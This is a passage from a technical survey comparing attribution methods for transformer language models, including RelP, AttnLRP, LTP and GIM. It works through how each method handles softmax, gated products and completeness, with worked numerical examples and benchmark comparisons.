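| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.391 → 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.395 → 0.569 | 0.230 → 0.549 |

These large gains come from the LRP rules for normalisation, activation functions and, in the Qwen2 and Gemma models, gated products. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list fixing attention weights among the LRP rules for transformers, but they state in their appendix that they used no attention-specific rule in these experiments, so the gains are not evidence for fixing attention weights. They found smaller gains for attention outputs than elsewhere and suggest that choosing rules for self-attention more carefully could help.

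In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) leave the forward pass of Llama 3.1 8B unchanged but treat the attention weights, the normalisation divisors and part of the activation function as constants in the backward pass. They developed this method at the same time as Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, and adopted the name RelP. They prove that the resulting scores are complete if one further rule applies.

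### Why the gradient of a product needs halving

With fixed weights and divisors, attention and normalisation are linear, so gradient times input already gives exact sums there. The remaining obstacle is the gated MLP, which computes two linear functions of its input, passes one of them through the SiLU, and multiplies the results. Arora and colleagues also fix the factor by which the SiLU multiplies its input, which leaves

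$$h(x) = s \odot (W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x),$$

where $s$ is constant and $\odot$ multiplies element by element. Both factors scale with the input, so doubling $x$ quadruples $h$. Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions says that a function which grows with the $k$-th power of the scale satisfies $\sum_i x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i = k f$. Here $k$ is 2, so gradient times input counts the output twice, just as it did for $x_1x_2$.

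Suppose the gate is $x_1 + x_2$ and the second factor is $2x_1$, with no constant. At (1, 2) the factors are 3 and 2, so the output is 6. The derivatives are 8 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$, so gradient times input gives 8 and 4, a total of 12. The half rule divides the gradient through the product by two, so the shares become 4 and 2, a total of 6.

Without the half rule, attribution doubles at every gated MLP it passes through. A path through ten of them would receive 1,024 times its proper share, while a path that bypasses them all would receive the correct amount. The error therefore changes the ranking of components as well as the total, which is perhaps the clearest reason to enforce the sum layer by layer.

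The proof needs no numerical integration or second backward pass. It also avoids the small deviations that Ali and colleagues saw, because the formulas for Llama's layers contain no learned constants that could absorb relevance.

Arora and colleagues tested the scores on subject-verb agreement, for example whether "The secretaries near the cars" should continue with "have" or "has". They ranked neurons on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the top ones, replaced the rest with their average activations, and measured on 40 new pairs how much of the model's preference survived. About 200 neurons preserved nearly all of it. Integrated gradients, with ten backward passes instead of one, did worse in almost all settings. (Papers on circuits also use "completeness" for something else, namely how little of the behaviour remains when one removes the circuit.)

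In another experiment, they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Among the 257 neurons with high scores, they found a group related to Texas. When they suppressed this group, the model answered with the capitals of other states. They suppressed the neurons in the original model, so the neurons they found using the scores do affect its answer.

The results were less clear on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, where the components are whole attention heads and MLPs. The score is the average gap between a circuit's performance and the full model's, so lower is better. RelP averaged 0.08 over five tasks, the same as a baseline that uses ordinary gradients, although Arora and colleagues reported only their best RelP variant. None of these experiments separates the effect of fixing the attention weights from that of the other changes. In comparisons with AttnLRP,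 which does send relevance through the softmax, the better method varies by model family.

### Tokens that only direct attention

Holding the attention weights fixed keeps the sum exact but ignores the influence of the queries and keys. Ali and colleagues note that the tokens supplying the queries are disconnected from the output and receive zero relevance. A token that affects the head's output only by changing the attention weights therefore gets no credit.

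Suppose a prompt lists "red" and "blue" and then asks for the first or the second. An attention head copies the requested colour to the output, and its result is the logit of "red" minus the logit of "blue". "Red" has a value of 4 and "blue" has a value of −4. The word "first" or "second" has a value of zero and receives almost no attention, but it sets the query $s$, which is 1 for "first" and −1 for "second". The attention scores are $1.5s$ for "red" and $-1.5s$ for "blue".

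| | Prompt with "first" | Prompt with "second" |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights of "red" and "blue" | 0.953, 0.047 | 0.047, 0.953 |
| Output | 3.62 | −3.62 |
| Share of "red" | 3.81 | 0.19 |
| Share of "blue" | −0.19 | −3.81 |
| Share of "first" or "second" | 0 | 0 |

In both prompts the shares add up to the output, but the word that differs scores zero, even though changing it from "first" to "second" reverses the answer. Comparing the two explanations shows that the head switched from one colour to the other, but not which word caused the switch.

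The scores also fail to sum exactly when the output is measured against a baseline. Suppose an experimenter uses the prompt with "second" as the baseline and multiplies the change in each token by the gradient, as attribution patching does. The output differs by 7.24 between the prompts, but every token's score is zero, because the two colours have not changed and the gradient for the word that did change is zero. Fixed attention weights therefore satisfy only the plain form of completeness, in which the scores sum to the output itself.

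Researchers who fix the weights generally accept this limit. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, states that its graphs show where information flows through attention, but not why the model attends where it does. It leaves that question to future work as a separate, harder problem, and notes that earlier circuit tracing in language models accepted the same restriction to keep the problem tractable. On this view, the colour example contains no error, because the words "red" and "blue" supply everything the head writes to the output. The choice between them requires a separate analysis.

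Defenders can also point out that keeping the sum exact would mean deducting any credit for "first" from the colours, and the exact sum does not determine how to divide the deduction between them. With the keys held constant, the gradient through the softmax gives the word a score of 1.08, which raises the total from 3.62 to 4.70, so 1.08 would have to be deducted. The gradient also does not reliably detect such words. If the attention scores were $5s$ and $-5s$, changing "first" to "second" would still reverse the answer, from about 4 to −4, but the softmax would be saturated and the word's score would be only 0.004.

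## Second position: keep the gradient and let a bias term absorb the rest

With attention weights held fixed, the word "first" in the colour example receives zero relevance, although it determines which colour the head copies. To credit such a word, a method must propagate relevance through the softmax to the queries and keys. AttnLRP and LTP both do this by linearizing the softmax at the observed scores. They leave the derivatives unchanged, so every factor stays bounded, and assign the relevance that the derivatives don't account for to a bias term.

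### How AttnLRP divides relevance at a softmax

An attention head's output is a sum of products, each an attention weight times a value. AttnLRP assigns half of each product's relevance to the weight and half to the value. Achtibat and colleagues derive this equal split from the tangent of a product and from Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing a joint result. They prove that without the split, LRP's proportional rule would pass back twice the relevance that arrived, once through the weights and once through the values.

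Let $R'_j$ be the relevance that reaches attention weight $j$ in this way. For each unit of it, the tangent passes $x_i(1-s_i)$ to score $i$ if the unit comes from that score's own weight, and $-x_i s_i$ if it comes from another weight. Adding up what score $i$ receives from all the weights gives the rule:

$$R_i = x_i(1-s_i)R'_i - x_i s_i\sum_{j\neq i}R'_j = x_i\Big(R'_i - s_i\sum_j R'_j\Big).$$

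The bracket compares the relevance that weight $i$ received with what it would have received if the total were spread in proportion to the weights. The formula contains no division, so a small denominator can't make the result explode.

In the earlier example, the three tokens have scores (2, 1, 0) and values 1, 4 and −2. The head's output is 1.464, the sum of the products 0.665, 0.979 and −0.180. The attention weights receive half of each product, or 0.732 in total. The rule then assigns −0.309, 0.310 and 0 to the three scores. The signs are right for the first two tokens, because the first token's value is below the head's output and the second's is above it, so more attention to the first lowers the output and more attention to the second raises it. But the three attributions add up to only 0.002, and the bias absorbs the other 0.730, about half of the head's output.

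How much gets through depends on how the scores and values go together. If the relevance at the head equals its output, the scores receive a total of

$$\sum_i R_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j s_j\,(x_j-m)\,v_j,$$

where $m$ is the weighted mean of the scores. This is half the attention-weighted covariance between scores and values, the same quantity that Ali and colleagues found in the error of gradient times input. In the example the covariance is almost zero, because the token with the highest score does not have the highest value. If the first two tokens exchanged values, the output would be 2.726, and the scores would receive 0.637 of the 1.363 that reached the weights.

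### Is the absorbed relevance lost?

Achtibat and colleagues justify the bias by what a function returns when all its inputs are zero. Matrix multiplication and RMSNorm, the normalisation in Llama models, return zero, so they want the rules for these operations to conserve relevance exactly. The softmax over $N$ inputs returns $1/N$ for each. That output cannot be attributed to any input, so they argue that a linear version of the softmax should include a bias.

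They also deny that the missing relevance breaks the sum in any serious sense. Bach and colleagues had treated the learned constant of a linear layer as an extra neuron whose activation is always 1, and counted its share towards the total. Achtibat and colleagues treat the relevance absorbed by the softmax bias the same way, regarding it as "preserved, rather than lost".

Arras and colleagues accept this reading but note that the rule is gradient times input applied to the softmax layer, and that it does not conserve relevance between the layer's outputs and inputs. They mention that ordinary LRP can be checked by setting every learned bias in the model to zero, after which the token scores must add up to the logit. Softmax has no learned bias to set to zero, so with AttnLRP a wrong total after this check could come from the rule itself or from a programming error.

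This accounting cannot separate good rules from bad ones, because any shortfall can be recorded as a bias. At normalisation layers, the tangent at the observed input would leave about 99% of the relevance to the bias, and Achtibat and colleagues reject it as not meaningful. They take the tangent at zero instead, which leads back to Ali and colleagues' fixed divisor. At a saturated softmax, the tangent at the observed input also leaves nearly everything to the bias, but they keep it. They justify the different treatment with the $1/N$ argument, but that argument supports a bias of at most $1/N$, which is 0.001 in a text of 1,000 tokens.

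A different problem arises when all of a head's tokens have the same value. If all three values are 2, the output is 2 whatever the attention weights are. The rule correctly gives the scores no credit, but it gives the values only half of the output and assigns the other half to the bias. A method with fixed attention weights would credit the values with the full 2, since they produced all of it. So part of the bias is credit that the equal split removed from the values, and the softmax's default does not explain that part.

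For image transformers, Achtibat and colleagues propose a variant that keeps only positive contributions but still includes the bias. For the first attention weight at scores (2, 1, 0), the first score receives 54% of the relevance, the bias receives 46%, and the other two scores receive none. The divisor is the sum of the positive terms. It cannot reach zero because it is never smaller than the attention weight. Like Voita and colleagues' method, this variant cannot represent evidence against a prediction, and it takes more computation than the original rule.

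### A constant that the softmax ignores

Adding the same constant $c$ to all the scores changes neither the attention weights nor the relevance that reaches those weights. It does change the relevance of the individual scores, because the rule multiplies by $x_i$. The changes cancel in the total, since the attention weights sum to one:

$$\sum_i c\Big(R'_i - s_i\sum_j R'_j\Big) = c\Big(\sum_i R'_i - \sum_j R'_j\Big) = 0.$$

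The table applies the rule to the three-token head after adding different constants to its scores.

| Constant | Scores | Relevance of first score | Second score | Third score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | (3, 2, 1) | −0.463 | 0.621 | −0.156 | 0.002 |
| 0 | (2, 1, 0) | −0.309 | 0.310 | 0 | 0.002 |
| −1 | (1, 0, −1) | −0.154 | 0 | 0.156 | 0.002 |
| −2 | (0, −1, −2) | 0 | −0.310 | 0.312 | 0.002 |

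The head behaves the same way in all four rows, but the second score's relevance falls from 0.621 to −0.310, which checking the total would not reveal.

The origin of such a constant determines whether it distorts the explanation of the input. Some transformers add a learned vector to every key, which shifts all of a query's scores by the same amount unless the model also rotates the keys to encode their position, as Llama does. This kind of constant doesn't distort the explanation of the input, because in the next backward step the learned vector absorbs its part of the keys' relevance and the contributions to the query cancel. It distorts only the relevance of the attention scores, which matters when studying the inside of the head.

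A constant can also come from a component shared by all token embeddings. In that case, no parameter absorbs it. Some tokens gain relevance through the keys and others lose the same total amount, even though the shared component does not affect where the head attends.

Subtracting the weighted mean $m$ from every score before applying the rule would remove the dependence. The three scores would then receive −0.066, −0.178 and 0.246. This measures each score against $m$, which is a more natural reference for a softmax than zero. But the sum is the same either way, so conservation is no reason to prefer subtracting the mean.

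### How LTP passes a target backward

LTP also works backward from the output, but it passes down a vector instead of relevance scores. *Dual Path Attribution* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026), the LTP paper under an earlier title, calls this vector the effective target.

It starts as the direction that raises the logit of the chosen token. If a component writes a vector $y$ directly to the end of the residual stream, its direct contribution to the logit is the product $y \cdot t$, where $t$ is the target. Most components act on the logit through later layers instead, so LTP converts the target into an equivalent one for each earlier layer. Going down through layer $l$, it first handles the MLP and then the attention heads:

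$$t_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} = t^{(l+1)} + g_{\text{MLP}}\big(t^{(l+1)}\big), \qquad t^{(l)} = t_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} + g_{\text{att}}\big(t_{\text{mid}}^{(l)}\big).$$

The first term in each equation represents the residual stream, which carries information past the block unchanged. The second term represents the route through the block, where LTP has replaced each non-linear part with a linear one. A component's score is its output multiplied by the target at that point. A prompt token's score is its embedding multiplied by the target at the bottom layer. One backward pass therefore gives the scores of all tokens, heads and neurons.

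Inside an attention head, the target takes three paths. Let $\lambda_i$ be the target at token $i$ after the head's output matrix maps it into value space. The value path treats the attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ as constants and passes $\alpha_{ij}\lambda_i$ to the value of token $j$. This is the same calculation as in the first position.

The query and key paths both need the derivative of the head's contribution with respect to each attention score. Jantsch and colleagues derive it by differentiating the softmax:

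$$\delta_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\,(v_j-\mu_i)\cdot\lambda_i, \qquad \mu_i = \sum_k \alpha_{ik}v_k.$$

The vector $\mu_i$ is the average value under the attention weights. If token $j$'s value contributes more to the target logit than $\mu_i$ does, attending more to that token would raise the logit, so $\delta_{ij}$ is positive. In the three-token head, the $\delta$ values are −0.309, 0.621 and −0.312. They always sum to zero because adding the same amount to every score leaves the attention weights unchanged.

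An attention score is the product of a query and a key, so each receives $\delta_{ij}$ multiplied by the other. The query at position $i$ gets $\sum_j \delta_{ij}k_j/\sqrt{d_k}$, and the key of token $j$ gets $\sum_i \delta_{ij}q_i/\sqrt{d_k}$. In models that rotate queries and keys to encode position, LTP undoes the rotation. The learned matrices then map the results back into the residual stream.

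### What the path weights do

Adding the three paths at full strength would count some contributions more than once. LTP therefore combines them with weights that sum to one:

$$g_{\text{head}} = c_V\,g_V + c_Q\,g_Q + c_K\,g_K, \qquad c_V+c_Q+c_K=1.$$

By default, the value path has a weight of one half, the query and key paths have one quarter each, and the two factors of a gated MLP have one half each. Jantsch and colleagues use these weights to preserve the sum and to keep the target from growing out of control as it passes down.

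In a gated MLP, the weights achieve both aims, as the half rule does. Each of the two paths reproduces the neuron's whole output on its own, so the output is counted exactly once however the weights divide it between the paths.

In an attention head, the weights limit growth but do not preserve the sum. The value path reproduces the head's output, while the query path and the key path each reproduce the covariance between scores and values. For a head whose output is a single number $o$, the total that LTP passes back is therefore

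$$c_V\,o + (c_Q+c_K)\,\mathrm{Cov}(z,v).$$

This equals the output if $c_V$ is 1, which means fixed attention weights, and otherwise only if the covariance happens to equal the output.

In the colour example with the default weights, LTP now gives "first" a score of 0.27, "red" 2.04 and "blue" 0.04, for a total of 2.35 out of 3.62. The word that directs attention gets credit, but about a third of the output is missing from the total. If the attention scores were 5 and −5 instead of 1.5 and −1.5, "first" would receive only about 0.001, and half of the output would be missing. The tangent rule therefore loses the most output when the query and key paths receive the least credit.

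With the default weights, LTP's rules inside each layer are the same as AttnLRP's, apart from tiny stabilising constants and the treatment of learned biases. Both methods give half of a head's relevance to the values, send the other half through the tangent of the softmax, and then split what arrives equally between queries and keys. They also hold the normalisation divisor fixed and divide a gated product equally. This equivalence uses the gate formula from the appendix of Jantsch and colleagues, which includes the second factor of the product that the formula in their main text omits. Unlike AttnLRP, LTP also allows other weights.

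### Opposite choices for the gate and the softmax

For the SiLU in a gated MLP, LTP uses the ratio rule rather than the tangent. At an input of 1, the SiLU outputs 0.731. The ratio rule attributes exactly 0.731 to the input, while the tangent would attribute 0.928.

However, the ratio can misstate how the function responds. At an input of −2, the SiLU's derivative is −0.091, so raising the input slightly lowers the output, but the ratio is positive, at 0.119. LTP therefore preserves the sum rather than the true slope at the gate, and does the reverse at the softmax.

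This is the trade that Jantsch and colleagues describe in their footnote on a "robust gradient", which adds that the method otherwise supports completeness. Unlike the slopes of the ratio rule at a softmax, the derivative $\delta_{ij}$ cannot explode when an attention score is near zero. It can be rewritten as

$$\delta_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}(1-\alpha_{ij})\,(v_j-\bar v_{-j})\cdot\lambda_i,$$

where $\bar v_{-j}$ is the average value of the other tokens. Since $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ is at most one quarter, $\delta_{ij}$ is never more than a quarter of the difference between token $j$'s value and that average, measured along the target. But the same factor goes to zero when the attention weight is close to 0 or 1. A robust gradient in this sense is bounded but not always informative.

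### How losses add up across layers

In a real layer, the softmax rule probably absorbs a smaller share of the relevance than in the small examples, because much of the relevance bypasses the attention heads through the residual stream. But the losses compound across layers. Llama-3.1-8B, the main model used to test LTP, has 32 layers. If each layer lost 2% of the relevance that reached it, about 52% would remain at the input. If each layer lost 5%, about 19% would remain.

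One could measure the loss in a given model by comparing the sum of LTP's scores with the sum at a value weight of 1, where there is no loss at the softmax.

The loss depends on the covariance in each head, so a token whose information passes through several heads may lose much more than one whose information stays in the residual stream. The tokens' ranking can change when they lose different proportions. The bias can also be negative, as in the long text where one token received half the attention. Gains and losses then partly cancel, so a nearly correct total may hide larger errors in individual heads.

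### Faithfulness of LTP

The table gives total faithfulness scores (recovery minus disruption) for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Known 1000 contains short factual completions, SQuAD has questions about a passage, and IMDb has film reviews. DePass uses a second forward pass to split the model's hidden states into contributions.

| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD v2.0 | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
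| Gradient times input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| DePass | 16.28 | 59.16 | −15.84 |
| Attention weights, last layer | 19.57 | 60.08 | 11.89 |
| Attention weights, mean | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

LTP has the highest total on all three datasets. Its lead is large on IMDb, but on SQuAD it is only 2.4 points ahead of the mean attention weights, which take almost no computation. On Known 1000 and SQuAD, raw attention weights are slightly better at finding tokens whose removal hurts the prediction, but LTP has a higher total because the tokens it ranks highest are better at preserving the prediction on their own.

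Jantsch and colleagues base their results on a single run. In their sensitivity analysis, the same model with the same default weights scores 38.26 on IMDb instead of 30.17, so a gap of two or three points is weak evidence. The overall pattern is more convincing because, across six models, LTP has the best total in ten of twelve combinations of model and dataset. It loses to mean attention on IMDb with Llama-2-7B-Chat (26.32 to 31.85) and to DePass on Known 1000 with Qwen3-4B (15.83 to 20.50).

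They rank internal components (attention heads and MLP neurons) and then restore or remove them in order. On Known 1000 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, LTP scores 123.50, against 92.77 for a baseline that ranks attention heads by the size of their activations. Scores can exceed 100 because a well-chosen set of components may give the correct token a higher probability than the full model does. On the task with sentences about Anna and Tom, the same baseline scores 92.92 and LTP scores 86.87. Jantsch and colleagues suggest that LTP misses components that suppress rival tokens, because it attributes a single logit rather than the final probability.

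On GPT-2 Large, attribution patching, which uses the ordinary gradient, beats LTP on both datasets, by 230.65 to 191.11 and by 142.03 to 112.31. GPT-2 Large is the only one of the six models without gated MLPs, and the only one where attribution patching wins on both datasets. LTP's advantage elsewhere may therefore come largely from how it treats gated products, but one model is not enough to establish this.

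None of these experiments tests the softmax rule. The appendices vary the path weights, and so the amount of relevance that passes through the softmax, but they never replace the tangent with another rule. Neither AttnLRP nor CP-LRP is among the baselines. Comparing with AttnLRP would mostly check the two implementations against each other, because the rules are so similar. Comparing with CP-LRP would show whether the method gets a better ranking in return for the lost relevance.

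Jantsch and colleagues expect LTP to be least accurate when the content a head copies and the place it copies from depend strongly on each other. Each path varies one factor while holding the others at their observed values, so the method misses effects that appear only when two factors change together.

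## Third position: change the softmax gradient to capture joint effects

AttnLRP and LTP both use the exact derivative of the softmax, which measures the effect of a tiny change to one attention score while the other scores stay fixed. Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025) argue in *GIM* that this is often the wrong quantity. If two tokens give a head the same information, changing either score alone barely changes the output, so the derivative gives almost no credit to either token, even though the head depends on the pair. Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), changes the softmax derivative to approximate the effect of changing several scores together.

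### Redundant tokens and self-repair

Self-repair is the tendency of a network to compensate when part of it is disabled. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found that when they disabled single attention heads, later components changed their behaviour and made up for part of the loss, although the repair was noisy. Edin and colleagues describe a form that occurs inside one attention head. Attention weights sum to one, so lowering one token's score shifts its weight to the others, mainly to those with the highest scores. If those tokens carry similar values, the output hardly changes.

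Suppose a passage names the same city twice and a head attends to both mentions. The scores are (3, 3, 0) and the values are (1, 1, 0), where the third token is unrelated. The attention weights are (0.488, 0.488, 0.024), and the output is 0.976. Setting the first score to zero moves most of its weight to the second mention, and the output falls by only 0.021. Setting the second score to zero has the same effect. But setting both to zero makes the weights equal and lowers the output by 0.309, more than seven times the sum of the separate effects.

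The derivative misses this joint effect too. Let $z$ be the model output, $a_j$ the attention scores, $s_j$ the attention weights, and $g_j = \partial z/\partial s_j$ the contribution of token $j$'s value per unit of attention. Because the weights sum to one, the derivative that LTP uses for its query and key paths can be written as

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j\sum_k s_k\,(g_j-g_k).$$

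The softmax gradient depends only on differences between contributions. If all the tokens with substantial weight contribute equally, their differences are zero, and only the tokens with little weight remain in the sum. Proposition 3.1 in *GIM* states that the gradient is close to zero when the contributions are similar across all positions whose attention weight exceeds a small threshold $\epsilon$.

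The formula also shows how close to zero it must be. Let $r$ be the total weight of the positions below the threshold. If contributions above the threshold differ by at most $\delta$, and all others differ from $g_j$ by at most $D$, then

$$\left|\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j}\right| \le s_j\,(\delta + D\,r).$$

In the example, $\delta$ is 0, $D$ is 1 and $r$ is 0.024, so the limit is 0.488 × 0.024, or about 0.012. That is also the exact gradient on each of the first two scores.

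### A higher temperature in the backward pass

A softmax with temperature $T$ divides each score by $T$ before exponentiating. A temperature of 2 halves the differences between scores, so large weights shrink and small ones grow. GIM doesn't change the forward pass, so the model's predictions stay the same. In the backward pass, it recomputes the attention weights at a temperature of 2 and uses them in the ordinary derivative formula.

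In the example with two mentions of the city, the recomputed weights are (0.450, 0.450, 0.100). The unrelated token now has four times its former weight, so the cancellation is less complete, and the gradient on each of the first two scores rises from 0.012 to 0.045. A true derivative of the softmax at temperature 2 would also contain a factor of $1/T$, which would halve this to 0.023. GIM leaves this factor out, according to code comments in the software library PyHealth, which omits it in its own implementation to match the reference code by Edin and colleagues.

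GIM also holds the normalisation divisor fixed, as Ali and colleagues do, and halves gradients through products. In an attention head, this leaves half of the gradient for the values and a quarter each for the queries and keys. These fractions are the defaults in GIM's software package, *gim explain*, and are also LTP's default path weights. At a temperature of 1, GIM would therefore treat an attention head as AttnLRP and LTP do, so the temperature is its only new element there.

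The higher temperature does not restore completeness. Multiplying each score by its gradient and adding the results gives 0.071 with the ordinary derivative and 0.271 with GIM's, while the output is 0.976. When the values are included and every product is halved, the totals rise to 0.523 and 0.623. GIM recovers a little more of the output in this case, but no rule makes the total equal the output.

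0.271 is much closer to 0.309, the drop when both scores go to zero. The table repeats the calculation for other scores, with the values still (1, 1, 0).

| Attention scores | Estimate with ordinary gradient | Estimate at temperature 2 | True effect of setting both scores to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 0.131 | 0.179 | 0.178 |
| (3, 3, 0) | 0.071 | 0.271 | 0.309 |
| (6, 6, 0) | 0.007 | 0.142 | 0.332 |
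| (10, 10, 0) | 0.0002 | 0.033 | 0.333 |

The temperature delays saturation but doesn't prevent it. At scores of 10, the estimate is again only a tenth of the true effect.

A higher temperature can also weaken a gradient that was already informative. In the earlier example of a long text, one token has a score of 6.91 and half of the attention, while 1,000 other tokens have scores of zero. If that token has a value of 1 and the rest have 0, the ordinary gradient with respect to its score is 0.25. At temperature 2, the other tokens get most of the recomputed attention, and the gradient falls to 0.030. GIM applies the same temperature to every head, including heads like this one that have no redundancy to correct for.

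### Looking for self-repair in real models

To find cases in language models, Edin and colleagues ranked attention weights by $g_j s_j$, the weight times its contribution. They kept the heads that had a weight in the top 1% and gave at least two tokens a weight above 0.01. They counted a head as a case of self-repair if the coefficient of variation of the contributions across those tokens (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was below 0.1. Every input contained such cases, averaging 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset.

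These counts depend on the thresholds, which Edin and colleagues chose to get a manageable set of cases to plot. The criteria are also looser than the proposition. In a passage of about 900 tokens, two tokens could have weights of 0.05 and all the others 0.001. The procedure would compare only those two, although the rest hold 90% of the attention and could keep the gradient well above zero. Another weakness is that the coefficient of variation measures differences relative to the mean, so contributions of 10 and 10.5 count as similar but 0 and 0.5 do not. The softmax gradient depends only on the difference, which is the same for both pairs.

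In a more direct test, Edin and colleagues took the cases they had identified and ablated the two largest attention scores separately and then together. They measured the change in $\sum_k g_k s_k$ instead of running the rest of the model, so that later components could not compensate. With Llama-3.2 1B on FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia, the joint effect was consistently larger than the sum of the separate effects. The ordinary gradient also underestimated the joint effect, and the temperature-adjusted gradient came closer. They found the same pattern in other models and with three scores instead of two.

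This is good evidence that redundancy hides attention scores and that the higher temperature partly corrects for it. But it covers only heads that Edin and colleagues had selected for redundancy, so it doesn't show whether the correction does harm in other heads.

### Results on a circuit benchmark

The most prominent result for GIM comes from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which compares methods of finding circuits. Each method scores the connections, or edges, between a model's components. The benchmark keeps the highest-scoring edges, replaces the activations on the rest with those from a different prompt, and measures how strongly the reduced model prefers the correct answer over an incorrect one. A result of 0 means the reduced model keeps none of the full model's preference, and 1 means it keeps all of it.

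The circuit performance ratio (CPR) averages this result over circuits of different sizes, and the circuit-model distance (CMD) averages how far the result lies from 1. RelP did no better than ordinary gradients on CMD. The table gives averages over eleven combinations of model and task. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses the ordinary gradient. The two EAP-IG methods add integrated gradients, following *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024).

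| Method | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 1.30 | 0.10 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.56 | 0.07 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 0.07 |

GIM has a higher CPR than EAP-IG-inputs in all eleven combinations of task and model. The largest gain is on multiple-choice questions with Qwen-2.5, where CPR rises from 1.16 to 2.47. The smallest is on arithmetic with Llama-3.1, from 0.99 to 1.09, although Edin and colleagues name arithmetic as one of the tasks where GIM improves most. GIM takes about as much computation as attribution patching.

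A CPR of 2.13 means that the circuits favour the correct answer more than twice as strongly as the full model does, which is possible because a circuit can leave out components that favour the wrong answer. CPR therefore rewards a method for separating helpful components from harmful ones, but not for finding a circuit that behaves like the original model. GIM only ties with EAP-IG-inputs on the distance measure, which penalises overshooting.

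Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is better at telling positive from negative contributions. CMD ranks edges without regard to sign, so a method that correctly finds strong negative components must include them in the circuit, which lowers its performance. They consider this a flaw in the measure. Their objection is reasonable if the goal is to find the components that promote an answer, but the tie is more relevant if the goal is a small circuit that reproduces the model.

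### How much the temperature contributes

GIM combines three changes, so its circuit scores alone do not show whether the new softmax gradient helps. Edin and colleagues tested each change separately on input tokens, where experiments need less computation. In two removal tests, they replaced tokens with a space one after another. Comprehensiveness is the average relative drop in the output when the highest-ranked tokens are replaced first, and sufficiency is the same measure when the lowest-ranked are replaced first.

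The following averages are calculated from their results for five models and six datasets.

| Version | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Full GIM | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Without the temperature change | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Without the fixed normalisation divisor | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Without halving at products | 0.36 | 0.60 |

When Edin and colleagues removed the temperature change, the average effect was small and the results varied. Comprehensiveness got worse in 17 of the 30 model-dataset combinations, improved in nine and stayed the same in four. With Qwen-2.5 1.5B, both measures improved on five of the six datasets. Half of the net difference in comprehensiveness comes from one combination, Qwen-2.5 3B on hate speech, where the score fell from 0.63 to 0.50.

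Adding only the temperature change to ordinary gradients did not help either, and average comprehensiveness went from 0.38 to 0.37. Edin and colleagues argue that the three changes reinforce one another, since each contributes more in the full method than alone. That is plausible for the other two changes, but the 30 combinations provide little evidence of it for the temperature change.

They also varied the temperature while keeping the other changes. At a temperature of 100, the recomputed attention weights are almost equal whatever the scores are, so the backward pass through the softmax contains almost no information about where the head attends. On FEVER, raising the temperature from 1 to 100 changed comprehensiveness by at most 0.05 in all five models. Sufficiency changed by less than 0.1 in four of them, but worsened from 0.25 to 0.47 for Qwen-2.5 1.5B. For most of these models, then,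 the softmax gradient has little effect on the test results.

Much of an effect may bypass the attention scores. When *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) replaced a model's whole internal state at one point with the state from another prompt, holding the attention weights fixed preserved 90% of the effect. If the same is true of the tasks used to test GIM, even a much better softmax rule could change the token rankings only slightly.

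GIM still compares well with AttnLRP on these measures. In the 30 combinations where both have results, GIM has better comprehensiveness in 17 and better sufficiency in 21, while AttnLRP is better in 9 and 5, respectively. The two methods treat attention alike except for the temperature, but they differ in other parts of the network and use different reference inputs, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the softmax rule. The circuit results cannot isolate it either, because Edin and colleagues did not repeat the benchmark without the temperature change.

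### Individual and joint effects

The small individual effects in the city example are real. If an intervention changes only the first score, the output falls by just 0.021, and a gradient close to zero describes this correctly. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the right quantity depends on the causal question. They recommend the joint effect if the intervention would change several interacting scores, and the individual effect otherwise.

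The case for joint effects is strongest for components that affect several scores. A query contributes to every score at its position. If the query in the city example becomes zero, both scores fall to zero and the output drops by 0.309. The ordinary gradient estimates this drop at 0.071, which is wrong even though the query is a single component. A key belongs to only one token, so replacing it changes one score per query, and the individual effect is the relevant one.

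In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) propose a fix that keeps this distinction. Attribution patching often missed important queries and keys when the softmax was saturated, so for each replaced query or key, they recompute the attention weights and multiply the actual change in each weight by the gradient with respect to that weight. In the city example, this gives the correct 0.309 for removing the query, and 0.021 for setting one score to zero. Correcting all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

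This approach needs a specific replacement for each query or key, and it accounts only for that change. An earlier component may affect the query and the keys of both mentions through many routes. Edin and colleagues point out that the number of routes grows exponentially with depth, so it is hard to tell which scores a change in an early layer will reach. GIM relies on the assumption that every change reaches all the interacting scores. Edin and colleagues call this assumption naive and suggest that future work should estimate when it holds. In a layer-by-layer comparison that included the softmax correction by Kramár and colleagues, GIM did best in the early layers, while integrated gradients had a slight advantage in the middle and late ones.

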